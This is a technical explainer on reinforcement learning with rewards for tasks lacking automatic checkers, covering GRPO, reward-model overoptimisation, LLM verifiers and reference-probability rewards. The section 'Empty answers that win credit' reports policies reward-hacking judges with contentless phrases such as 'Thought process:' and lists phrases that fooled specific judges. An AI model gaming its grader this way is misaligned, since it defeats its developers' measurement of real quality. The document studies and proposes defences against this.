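# Reinforcement learning for reasoning in domains without an automatic checker

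## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and where does it run out?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make attempts like the right ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where the program can compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests.

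A program can't check much of what people want from language models, such as whether advice to a worried patient is sound or whether a short story is good. Since 2025, researchers have tried to train models on these tasks in the same way, replacing the program with another source of reward. The requirements for that replacement depend on how the training loop uses rewards.

### One round of training

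Each round begins with a prompt, such as a competition math problem. The model being trained, called the policy, answers it several times. Each attempt is called a rollout and includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. The policy picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ, and often only some reach the correct answer. The checking program gives each rollout a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The update then raises the probability of the text in the better rollouts and lowers the probability of the text in the worse ones.

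The best-known run of this kind produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The model had no worked solutions to imitate. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags.

"Better" needs a point of comparison, and the run took it from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each rollout with the average of its own group. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

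Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.25. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The update pushes the policy towards the correct rollout with a weight of 1.73 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.58. The advantages add up to zero, as they always do under this formula.

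Two mechanisms limit how much the policy changes during training. Clipping caps how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a rollout's probability. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy of itself.

Now suppose all four rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, the formula is then undefined, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero. The same happens when all four rollouts are correct. The policy learns nothing from the rewards in these "silent" groups, and the computing time is wasted. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share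 of silent groups as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of rollouts per group. With 16 rollouts, 44% of groups are silent on a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, and 85% on a problem it solves one time in a hundred. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update is strongest when half the rollouts succeed, so *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural curriculum that concentrates learning on problems the policy solves only some of the time.

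Dividing by the standard deviation gives a single success among 16 rollouts an advantage of 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions whose results vary little, but adds that removing the division gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the ones worth learning from.

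Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more when rewards can take values other than 0 and 1. GRPO accepts any number as a reward, and *DeepSeekMath* first used it with a learned reward model. Suppose a grader gives four essays 0.62, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.60. The formula turns those scores into advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, while two right and two wrong answers would get advantages of only 1 and −1. If the 0.01 gaps between essays are grading noise, the policy learns from that noise as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality.

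### What a programmed checker contributes

Results came quickly on problems with answer keys. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was reported to have improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. It is hard to say how much of a newer model's score on such a test comes from RLVR, because recent systems combine reinforcement learning with large-scale pretraining and more computation at answer time, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. A position paper, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), argues that readers should treat gains in "reasoning" as provisional until studies control for side effects such as poorer calibration and a reduced willingness to abstain.

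Still, the checker has three properties that any substitute has to match. It takes very little compute to compare two strings, and DeepSeek's run needed 512 verdicts at every step. The checker is also consistent, giving the same answer the same mark at step 10 and step 10,000. Finally, it is hard to fool, because fluent prose doesn't make a wrong number match the key. DeepSeek-AI gave this last property as a reason for keeping learned reward models out of its reasoning training, having seen policies exploit them in large runs. *Tulu 3* reports a small experiment on the same question, in which training on grade-school mathematics worked better with the program's verdict alone than with a reward model's score added to it.

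Checkers that are hard to fool still make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and found that rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". In one set of mathematics tests, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86 to 93% of the correct answers. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Unit tests for code tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty programs.

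Training can still work when a surprising number of rewards are wrong, provided the errors are random. One study in the review flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a seven-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, so not every model tolerates this much noise. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous, because each time it triggers one, it earns a reward that makes it more likely to do so again.

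A program can also check many requirements outside mathematics if they concern form, such as the number of paragraphs in an essay. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* were instructions with constraints that code can test. But code cannot check whether an essay persuades anyone.

### Three ways to lack a checker

Discussions of "non-verifiable" tasks tend to run together three situations that need different repairs.

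In the mildest case, a short correct answer exists and only its wording varies. For example, the reference answer to a question about which condition explains a patient's crushing chest pain and abnormal blood test may be "myocardial infarction". A string comparison would mark a rollout that ends with "heart attack" wrong, even though it is correct. This is the same problem as with "1/2" and "0.5", but much worse, because ordinary language has more synonyms than arithmetic has notations. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognised only 35 to 58% of correct answers on general-science questions. Here the substitute only has to decide whether two short phrases mean the same thing.

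A long reference answer is harder to use because a good answer can differ from it. Suppose a law professor has written a model memorandum on whether a tenant may withhold rent from a landlord who won't repair the heating. Another memorandum could rely on different cases, advise more caution, and serve the tenant just as well, so its resemblance to the professor's text would be a poor measure of its quality. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe makes this objection to BLEU and ROUGE, older automatic metrics that count the word sequences an output shares with a reference, and notes that several papers have found such scores correlate poorly with human preferences. The professor's memorandum is still useful because it contains the statute and the notice period that any competent answer would mention, but it is hard to separate those from the professor's own phrasing.

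A eulogy or the first chapter of a novel may have no reference answer. Somebody could write one, but a grader could learn very little from it about what another good eulogy would look like. Yang and colleagues observe that creative writing and open-ended questions may have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context, preferences or consequences that arrive much later. A grader therefore needs a standard from elsewhere, such as readers' choices, written criteria or another model's judgment.

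A single profession can involve all of these situations. Medicine, for example, includes diagnosing a disease, drafting a treatment plan, and talking to someone who is frightened. A claim that a method "works in medicine" therefore means little unless we know which of these tasks the researchers trained and tested it on.

### Preference models and over-optimisation

Before RLVR, developers usually used a preference model to provide the reward for open-ended tasks, and they still use this method. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A model then learns to give each response a score, r, so that differences between scores predict the annotators' choices. The standard Bradley-Terry formula sets the probability that response A beats response B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). A response that scores one point higher than another is predicted to win about 73% of the time.

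Preference labels extend training to tasks where quality is hard to define, because people who couldn't write down what makes a eulogy good can often say which of two they prefer. The drawback, according to Wolfe, is that one label has to represent every dimension of quality at once, so developers lose control over what the reward model rewards, and it may learn to favor length or formatting.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made it possible to measure how badly this can go under optimisation pressure. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its score the gold reward. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller preference models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies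 against these smaller models while tracking both scores. The proxy reward, which training maximises, kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

Gold reward under reinforcement learning followed the formula d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The α term describes the early gain, and the β term describes the loss that eventually overtakes it. Larger preference models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no more gold reward at a given distance from the start.

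Selection explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, picking the highest-scoring responses also favors those whose scores the noise happened to raise. When noise and quality vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real. But if the noise is normally distributed, true quality should still rise, just more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues saw it fall. They concluded that either the noise wasn't normally distributed or there was some other failure, such as responses so unlike the training data that the proxy score no longer tracked quality.

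Gains grow slowly with more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this holds, then once data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Both studies use a model in place of people, whose preferences are surely messier, and that seems unlikely to make the problem easier.

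DeepSeek limited its use of a reward it couldn't fully trust. Rule-based training alone had left DeepSeek-R1-Zero strong at mathematics but weak at conversation, with a score of 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model compares responses to everyday requests. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company added other training data and a preference model built on 66,000 pairs. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training risked reward hacking, in which the score rises but quality doesn't. The AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during that stage, but this gain should be discounted because a language model had also chosen the winners in the 66,000 pairs, so the reward and the test relied on a similar kind of grader. *DeepSeek-R1* states that a dependable reward for writing is difficult to construct and leaves scaling reinforcement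 learning on such tasks as an open challenge.

### Wei's claim about verifiability

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes this pattern in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, claiming that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be scored by how good they are rather than only passed or failed. Sudoku has nearly all of these properties. But fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet that someone invents in a minute takes years to test.

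This law is overstated. Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, and that those benchmarks were easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular, so his sample includes few of the tasks that could count against his claim. "Proportional" can't be taken literally either, since nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability. The weaker claim, that fast and accurate verification makes training much easier, fits all the evidence above, from the many rollouts GRPO needs to the fall in gold reward.

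Wei's more useful observation is that a task can be made easier to verify. Checking a solution to a competition problem is laborious from scratch but trivial with an answer key. Similarly, running code against good tests is quicker than reading through it. In both cases, somebody does the hard thinking once, in advance, which makes every later check easy. A rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading the answers to one prompt, is an attempt to do the same for the tenant's memorandum. Wei's example of a partial success is the request to name a Dutch football player. A list of famous players helps, but somebody still has to look up the answers that aren't on it.

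## Can a model judge whether a free-form answer matches a reference?

Differences in units or notation, as well as synonyms, can make programs reject correct answers. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule-based checker rejected "4.9 N·m" as the work needed to push a box because the key gave 4.9 J, although a newton-metre of work is a joule. The checker also rejected a correct equation for a line because the policy had left out the labels "x =", "y =" and "z =".

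Programmers can write a rule for each such case, but new cases keep turning up. Math-Verify, a widely used checker, parses formulas and compares them algebraically instead of character by character. But *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) found that it couldn't match −4ni with −4in, because the two answers differed in the order of the symbols and the typesetting of the imaginary unit. To match diagnoses, a programmer would need a medical thesaurus, and every other profession would need its own. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%.

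### How a model-based verifier assigns rewards

A model-based verifier is a second language model that compares the policy's answer with the reference answer. Its prompt contains the question, both answers and an instruction to decide whether they match. The question usually must be included because it determines how close the match must be. "The mid-1980s" might be acceptable in place of "1984" in a question about when a fashion began, but not in one about when a law took effect. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if the verifier outputs "yes" and 0 if it outputs "no", and the training algorithm uses these rewards just as it would use rewards from a program that checks answers.

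The reward can also be a fraction. A language model assigns a probability to every word it could produce next, so a developer can use the verifier's probability of "yes" as the reward. If that probability is 70%, the answer earns 0.7. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) scored mathematics solutions this way without a reference answer. Su and colleagues argue that a reference makes grading easier, because grading without one is as hard as finding the first mistake in a solution.

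Judging answers with a model takes far more computation than comparing strings. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts for each of 256 problems at every training step, which required 8,192 verdicts. The verifier also has to stay in memory during training. This is one reason *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) drops the verifier and rewards the policy's own probability of producing the reference answer.

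### Training small verifiers to imitate large ones

Large models make good verifiers but are expensive to run thousands of times per step, so two groups trained small ones on their verdicts.

Su and colleagues drew on two collections of Chinese exam questions, which they translated into English. One contained 773,000 school mathematics problems, whose reference answers often ran to dozens of words. The other contained 638,000 college-level questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics, psychology and chemistry. These were originally multiple-choice, but the researchers deleted the wrong options so that the policy had to produce its own answer. All the questions have settled answers, even those in medicine and law. The researchers released 570,000 examples.

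To build the verifier, the researchers ran a preliminary round of reinforcement learning on 40,000 of these questions, with four rollouts each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, judged whether each rollout matched the reference. The researchers then trained a verifier with seven billion parameters on the resulting 160,000 verdicts. Because the answers came from a policy that was still improving, they included the formatting errors and half-finished attempts that a verifier has to handle in practice. The researchers kept those 40,000 questions out of the main experiments.

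Those experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, which initially answered 15.0% of the college-level questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 24.2% with the rule-based reward, which checked whether the reference text appeared in the answer. It reached 27.3% when the reward was the small verifier's yes-or-no verdict, and 31.2% when the reward was the verifier's probability. In school mathematics, the model reached 57.2% with the rule and about 62% with the verifier. These runs used REINFORCE, an older algorithm of the same family as GRPO. Under a variant, REINFORCE++, probabilities were no better than yes-or-no verdicts on the college questions, so their advantage isn't dependable.

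The gap widened as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples. Accuracy on the college questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier. The rule may have taught the policy to reproduce the wording of answer keys rather than to answer questions. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) report this decline again in the ACL conference version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* and emphasise that their policy beat the 72-billion-parameter model by 8.6 points. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because in the 2025 results plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce the reference answers, already slightly outperformed the larger model, at 23.1% to 22.6%.

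The 2025 results are also circular, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both taught the verifier and graded the final test. Any mistakes the two models share would inflate the scores. The researchers found that Qwen's verdicts agreed closely with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only on ordinary answers.

Ma and colleagues avoided most of this problem by testing largely on multiple-choice benchmarks. They started with about five million instructions collected from the web, traced them back to pages with human-written answers, and used Google's Gemini models to pick out questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini then attempted each question eight times, and the researchers discarded those it always or never answered correctly, leaving about 230,000. They trained a verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters on Gemini's attempts and its judgments of them. The verifier writes out its reasoning before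 giving a verdict.

In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, the rule-based checker accepted 22.2% and the small verifier accepted 78.7%. The sample included no answers that Gemini had judged wrong, so these figures don't measure how often either one accepts a wrong answer.

The difference in training was much smaller than those figures suggest. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 51.6% before training. After 120 steps it reached 58.1% with the rules and 60.1% with the verifier, so the rules produced about three quarters of the gain even though they missed most correct answers. Rejecting a correct answer wastes a chance to learn, but it doesn't reward anything wrong. In a longer run with the verifier, the gains varied a lot by subject, with physics rising from 58.1% to 70.0% and law only from 26.0% to 29.2%.

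Some of the improvement may have little to do with the wider range of questions. A seven-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues trained on their full dataset scored 58.9% on MMLU-Pro. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained from the same base model with a focus on mathematics, scored 59.4%. Ma and colleagues' model scored higher on the other four general benchmarks, by between 0.3 and 7.9 points.

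### When the choice of verifier matters

Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared three verifiers by using each to train Qwen3-4B-Base on each of two problem sets. The first, DeepScaleR, consists of competition mathematics problems, mostly with short numerical answers. The second has about 249,000 graduate-level problems that they generated with a language model, with answers that are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The verifiers were Math-Verify, the 1.5-billion-parameter model from *General-Reasoner*, and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI that they simply prompted to compare answers.

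The choice of verifier made little difference when the policy was trained on the competition problems. Its average score across a range of benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 28.7 with Math-Verify, 29.9 with the small verifier and 30.5 with GPT-OSS-120B. After training on the graduate-level problems, the average was 16.3 with Math-Verify, 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9.5 with the small verifier, which was lower than before training. With the small verifier, the policy's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. The answers on that exam are plain numbers, so grading errors in the final test can't explain the drop.

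The small verifier had seemed fairly accurate beforehand. The researchers had collected answers on which Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed, and had human annotators decide which was right. On the 168 clear cases, o3 was right 94% of the time and Math-Verify 6%. This selection exaggerates Math-Verify's weakness because it excludes every answer on which Math-Verify and o3 agreed. The small verifier agreed with the annotators on 83% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B on 95%.

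Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training, but the kind of error probably matters as much as the number of errors. Their reported precision and recall imply that GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2 wrong answers and rejected 6 correct ones, while the small verifier accepted about 14 wrong answers and rejected about 5 correct ones.

### What wrong verdicts do to training

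If a policy gets 20% of its answers right, a verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 7% of right ones will give about 30% of its credit to wrong answers. These error rates are slightly worse than Qwen3-4B's on the same 168 cases, where it passed 8 of 93 wrong answers and failed 5 of 75 right ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 200 are right, and the verifier passes 186 of them. It also passes 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 80 of the 266 rollouts it credits are wrong.

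Training can still work despite these errors. A right answer receives an average reward of 0.93 and a wrong one 0.10, so the updates point in the right direction on average, though the gap between the two rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.83.

The problem is worse on hard questions. If only 2% of answers are right, the same verifier accepts about 19 right answers and 98 wrong ones per 1,000, so 84% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A group of 16 wrong rollouts should produce no update, but there is an 81% chance that the verifier accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO pushes the policy towards that rollout as strongly as it would towards a lone correct answer.

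If the verifier's mistakes are random, the policy updates they cause have no common direction and mostly cancel out over many questions. The updates stop cancelling out if the wrong answers that pass share a feature the policy can learn to produce.

### Empty answers that win credit

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a policy that learned to fool its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare its answers with the references. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted entirely of the words "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were some version of a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct,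 even though its prompt included the reference answer.

The researchers then tested ten empty answers on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that might open a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the response to every question in five test sets, three of mathematics and two of general questions. Since none of these responses contains an answer, every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate across all ten responses and five test sets, its highest rate for any one response on any one test set, and its agreement with human graders on 500 ordinary answers. The agreement measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected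 by chance.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Verifier of Ma and colleagues | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Verifier of Su and colleagues | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, averaged 12.4% but accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 57.7% of the questions in one mathematics set. All of these judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

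A grader's agreement with humans is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use in training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4o does, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. The 500 answers that people graded were all real attempts at the questions, so the comparison could not reveal this weakness. The same limitation applies to the agreement with GPT-4o that Su and colleagues used to justify their grader.

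Training can also push a policy toward an empty answer, because the judge may reward it more than real attempts. On the college exam questions from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, so that response gets an average reward of 0.67. Under the error rates in the example above, a policy that tries to answer and gets 20% right averages 0.266, and it would need to get about 69% right to do better than the empty response. Collapse isn't inevitable, since the policies that Su and colleagues trained against this same judge improved. A policy has to produce the empty phrase by chance before training can reinforce it.

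The verifier of Ma and colleagues accepted "Thought process:" as an answer on 87% of problems in one competition set and a blank space on 67% of another. When Aggarwal and colleagues used the same verifier in their experiments, it made the policy worse. That policy may have learned a similar shortcut, but this can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

Using a larger judge doesn't reliably fix the problem. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced rejecting empty answers with grading real ones accurately, and the false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the policy's answer. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to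 zero on grade-school mathematics. But the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general questions, where a verifier is most likely to need the question as context.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Repairs

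Blocking known phrases wouldn't work for long. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of short sentences for ones similar to their original phrases, and found that GPT-4o marked "Let's do this step by step." as correct on half of the grade-school problems.

They trained a more resistant verifier instead. They took 20,000 questions from the training data of Su and colleagues, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which was typically a statement such as that the problem requires finding the median and the average. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to the original 160,000 examples. None of the ten test phrases appeared in the new data. The resulting seven-billion-parameter verifier, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% at worst. It also agreed with human graders as well as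 GPT-4o did, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more answers overall.

Su and colleagues' verifier already had most of this resistance before the repair. It accepted only 1.1% of empty answers, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose verdicts it had learned from, accepted 66.8%. Su and colleagues had expected that training on the untidy output of a changing policy would make their verifier more robust. This result is consistent with that expectation, though the two models were also given different prompts.

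A simple program can block some empty answers before they reach the verifier. In *General-Reasoner*, a rollout with no identifiable final answer gets a reward of −0.5, so a response containing only "Thought process:" would be penalized. A policy could still give a colon as its final answer, which the verifier would then have to reject.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) used a stronger general-purpose judge instead of one trained to resist empty answers. Their policy's responses grew longer during training, whereas those in the collapsed run got shorter, and its scores improved on numerical tests that need no model to grade them. This is good evidence that the policy didn't find an empty phrase that the judge would accept. The evidence that the judge would reject such phrases is weaker, because the 168 test cases came from real attempts at the problems. Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty answers,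 all of them punctuation or opening phrases, and note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, still need testing.

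## Can the probability of a reference answer replace the checker?

Empty phrases could fool a judge because it read an answer that the policy had written. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* removes that answer from the reward calculation with a method called VeriFree. The policy writes only its reasoning, the training program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability that the policy itself assigns to that answer.

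For the patient with crushing chest pain, the reference answer is "myocardial infarction". One rollout infers a blocked artery from the abnormal blood test, and another attributes the pain to indigestion. If the policy would then write "myocardial infarction" with probability 0.6 after the first rollout and 0.02 after the second, those probabilities are the rewards. A single pass through the policy gives the probability of every word in the reference answer. A rollout that contains only "Thought Process:" receives the probability the policy would assign to the reference answer from the question alone, so the trick from the previous section doesn't raise the reward.

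### Why this equals an exact-match checker on average

Write x for the question, z for the reasoning, a for an answer and a* for the reference answer. π(a | x, z) is the policy's probability of writing a after that question and reasoning. An exact-match checker gives a reward of 1 if a is identical to a* and 0 otherwise. For a fixed piece of reasoning, its average reward over all the answers the policy might write is

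Σₐ π(a | x, z) · 1[a = a*] = π(a* | x, z)

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference answer, so the sum equals VeriFree's reward. If the probability of the reference answer is 0.3, a checker scoring one sampled answer returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always returns 0.3. This removes one source of randomness from training, and the paper proves that the variance of the gradient estimate can't be higher than with the checker. The proof assumes that only one string counts as correct.

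The gradient, which sets the direction of each update, has two terms:

π(a* | x, z) · [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, z)]

The first term makes reasoning more likely in proportion to its reward. In practice, VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts on the same question from the reward in this term, so reasoning that scores below that average becomes less likely. The second term is SFT on the reference answer, weighted by the reward. It teaches the policy to write "myocardial infarction" after reasoning that already points to that diagnosis, and has little effect after the reasoning about indigestion.

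Some related methods always set that weight to 1. The VeriFree paper gives an example in which the reasoning arrives at 7 apples but the correct answer is 6. With the weight fixed at 1, the update still trains the policy to write "6" after an argument for 7, which could teach it to disregard its own reasoning.

The method can match a model-based verifier on short answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with a verifier.

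### Rewards for longer answers

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59, but a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.000027. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.92, the 100-token answer's probability rises to 0.00024, a negligible gain compared with a typical reward on a short answer.

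Other methods combine the same token probabilities differently. The table applies each to the 100-token answer. p₁ to p_T are the probabilities of its T tokens, and P₁ to P_G are the probabilities of the whole answer after each of G rollouts.

| Reward | Formula | At 0.90 per token | At 0.92 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | 0.000027 | 0.00024 |
| RLPR, before a subtraction | (p₁ + … + p_T) / T | 0.90 | 0.92 |
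| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log p_T | −10.5 | −8.3 |
| JEPO, if all rollouts are alike | log[(P₁ + … + P_G) / G] | −10.5 | −8.3 |
| Perplexity, used by NOVER (lower is better) | exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T] | 1.11 | 1.09 |

All the rollouts in a group share one reference answer, so probability, log-probability and perplexity rank them in the same order, and a reward based only on rank would be the same for all three. The three measures differ in how far apart they score the rollouts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would stretch even the tiny gap in the first row to a normal size. VeriFree doesn't divide, and its second gradient term uses the raw probability as a weight, so both parts of its update nearly vanish when the reference answer is long.

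JEPO gives each group of rollouts one shared reward, the logarithm of the reference answer's mean probability across the group. Suppose that probability is 0.6 after one rollout and 0.01 after each of three others. The mean is 0.1575, so the reward is −1.85. Each rollout's advantage is this reward minus the reward computed without that rollout. The advantage is 2.76 for the good rollout and −0.27 for each of the others. Averaging the four log-probabilities instead would give −3.58, which understates how likely the policy is to produce the answer, since it succeeds whenever it reasons well.

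*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean token probability because a single unlikely token can distort the product. If a three-token answer's probabilities change from 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, the product grows fivefold while the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. On TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4% when trained with the mean and 33.5% when trained with the product. It scored 41.4% before this training. According to Yu and colleagues, VeriFree avoids this instability by leaving out prompts whose reference answers exceed seven tokens.

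The mean token probability has the opposite weakness, since it barely changes when one important token becomes unlikely. If the meaning of a 100-token answer depends on the word "not", and bad reasoning cuts that word's probability from 0.9 to 0.01, the mean drops by less than 0.01, while the answer's log-probability drops by 4.5.

RLPR also subtracts r′, the mean token probability of the reference answer when the policy does no reasoning, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Some answers are easy to guess from the question, so this is meant to reward only what the reasoning added. But r′ is the same for every rollout on a question, so comparing each rollout with its group's average cancels it out. The subtraction can therefore affect the advantages only through the clipping, which gives zero reward to any reasoning that made the answer less likely. Without this step, the score on TheoremQA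 was 2.7 points lower.

### How well the score separates right from wrong

Yu and colleagues tested their reward against human judgment. They sampled eight responses to each question, had people mark them, and kept 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones that had both right and wrong responses. They then measured the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so random scoring would average 0.5.

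On the mathematics questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.95 and the small verifier from *General-Reasoner* scored 0.92. On the general questions, their scores fell to 0.61 and 0.69. Yu and colleagues report that the probability reward beat the verifier by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general questions, even when a model with half a billion parameters computed it. This implies a score of at least 0.83 on general questions.

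This comparison favors graded scores. Two responses tie whenever a yes-or-no verifier gives them the same verdict, and each tie earns only half a point, while probabilities almost never tie. The success of such a small model also suggests that the task is easier than it looks. Reasoning usually states its conclusion before the final answer, so the model may only have to detect whether the reference repeats that conclusion.

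The benefit in training was modest. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.6 with RLPR, 52.6 with rule-based rewards and 49.4 with VeriFree. The model Ma and colleagues trained with their verifier scored 52.0. Llama-3.1-8B gained more from RLPR, scoring 42.3 compared with 38.5 with rule-based rewards.

### One comparison across short and long answers

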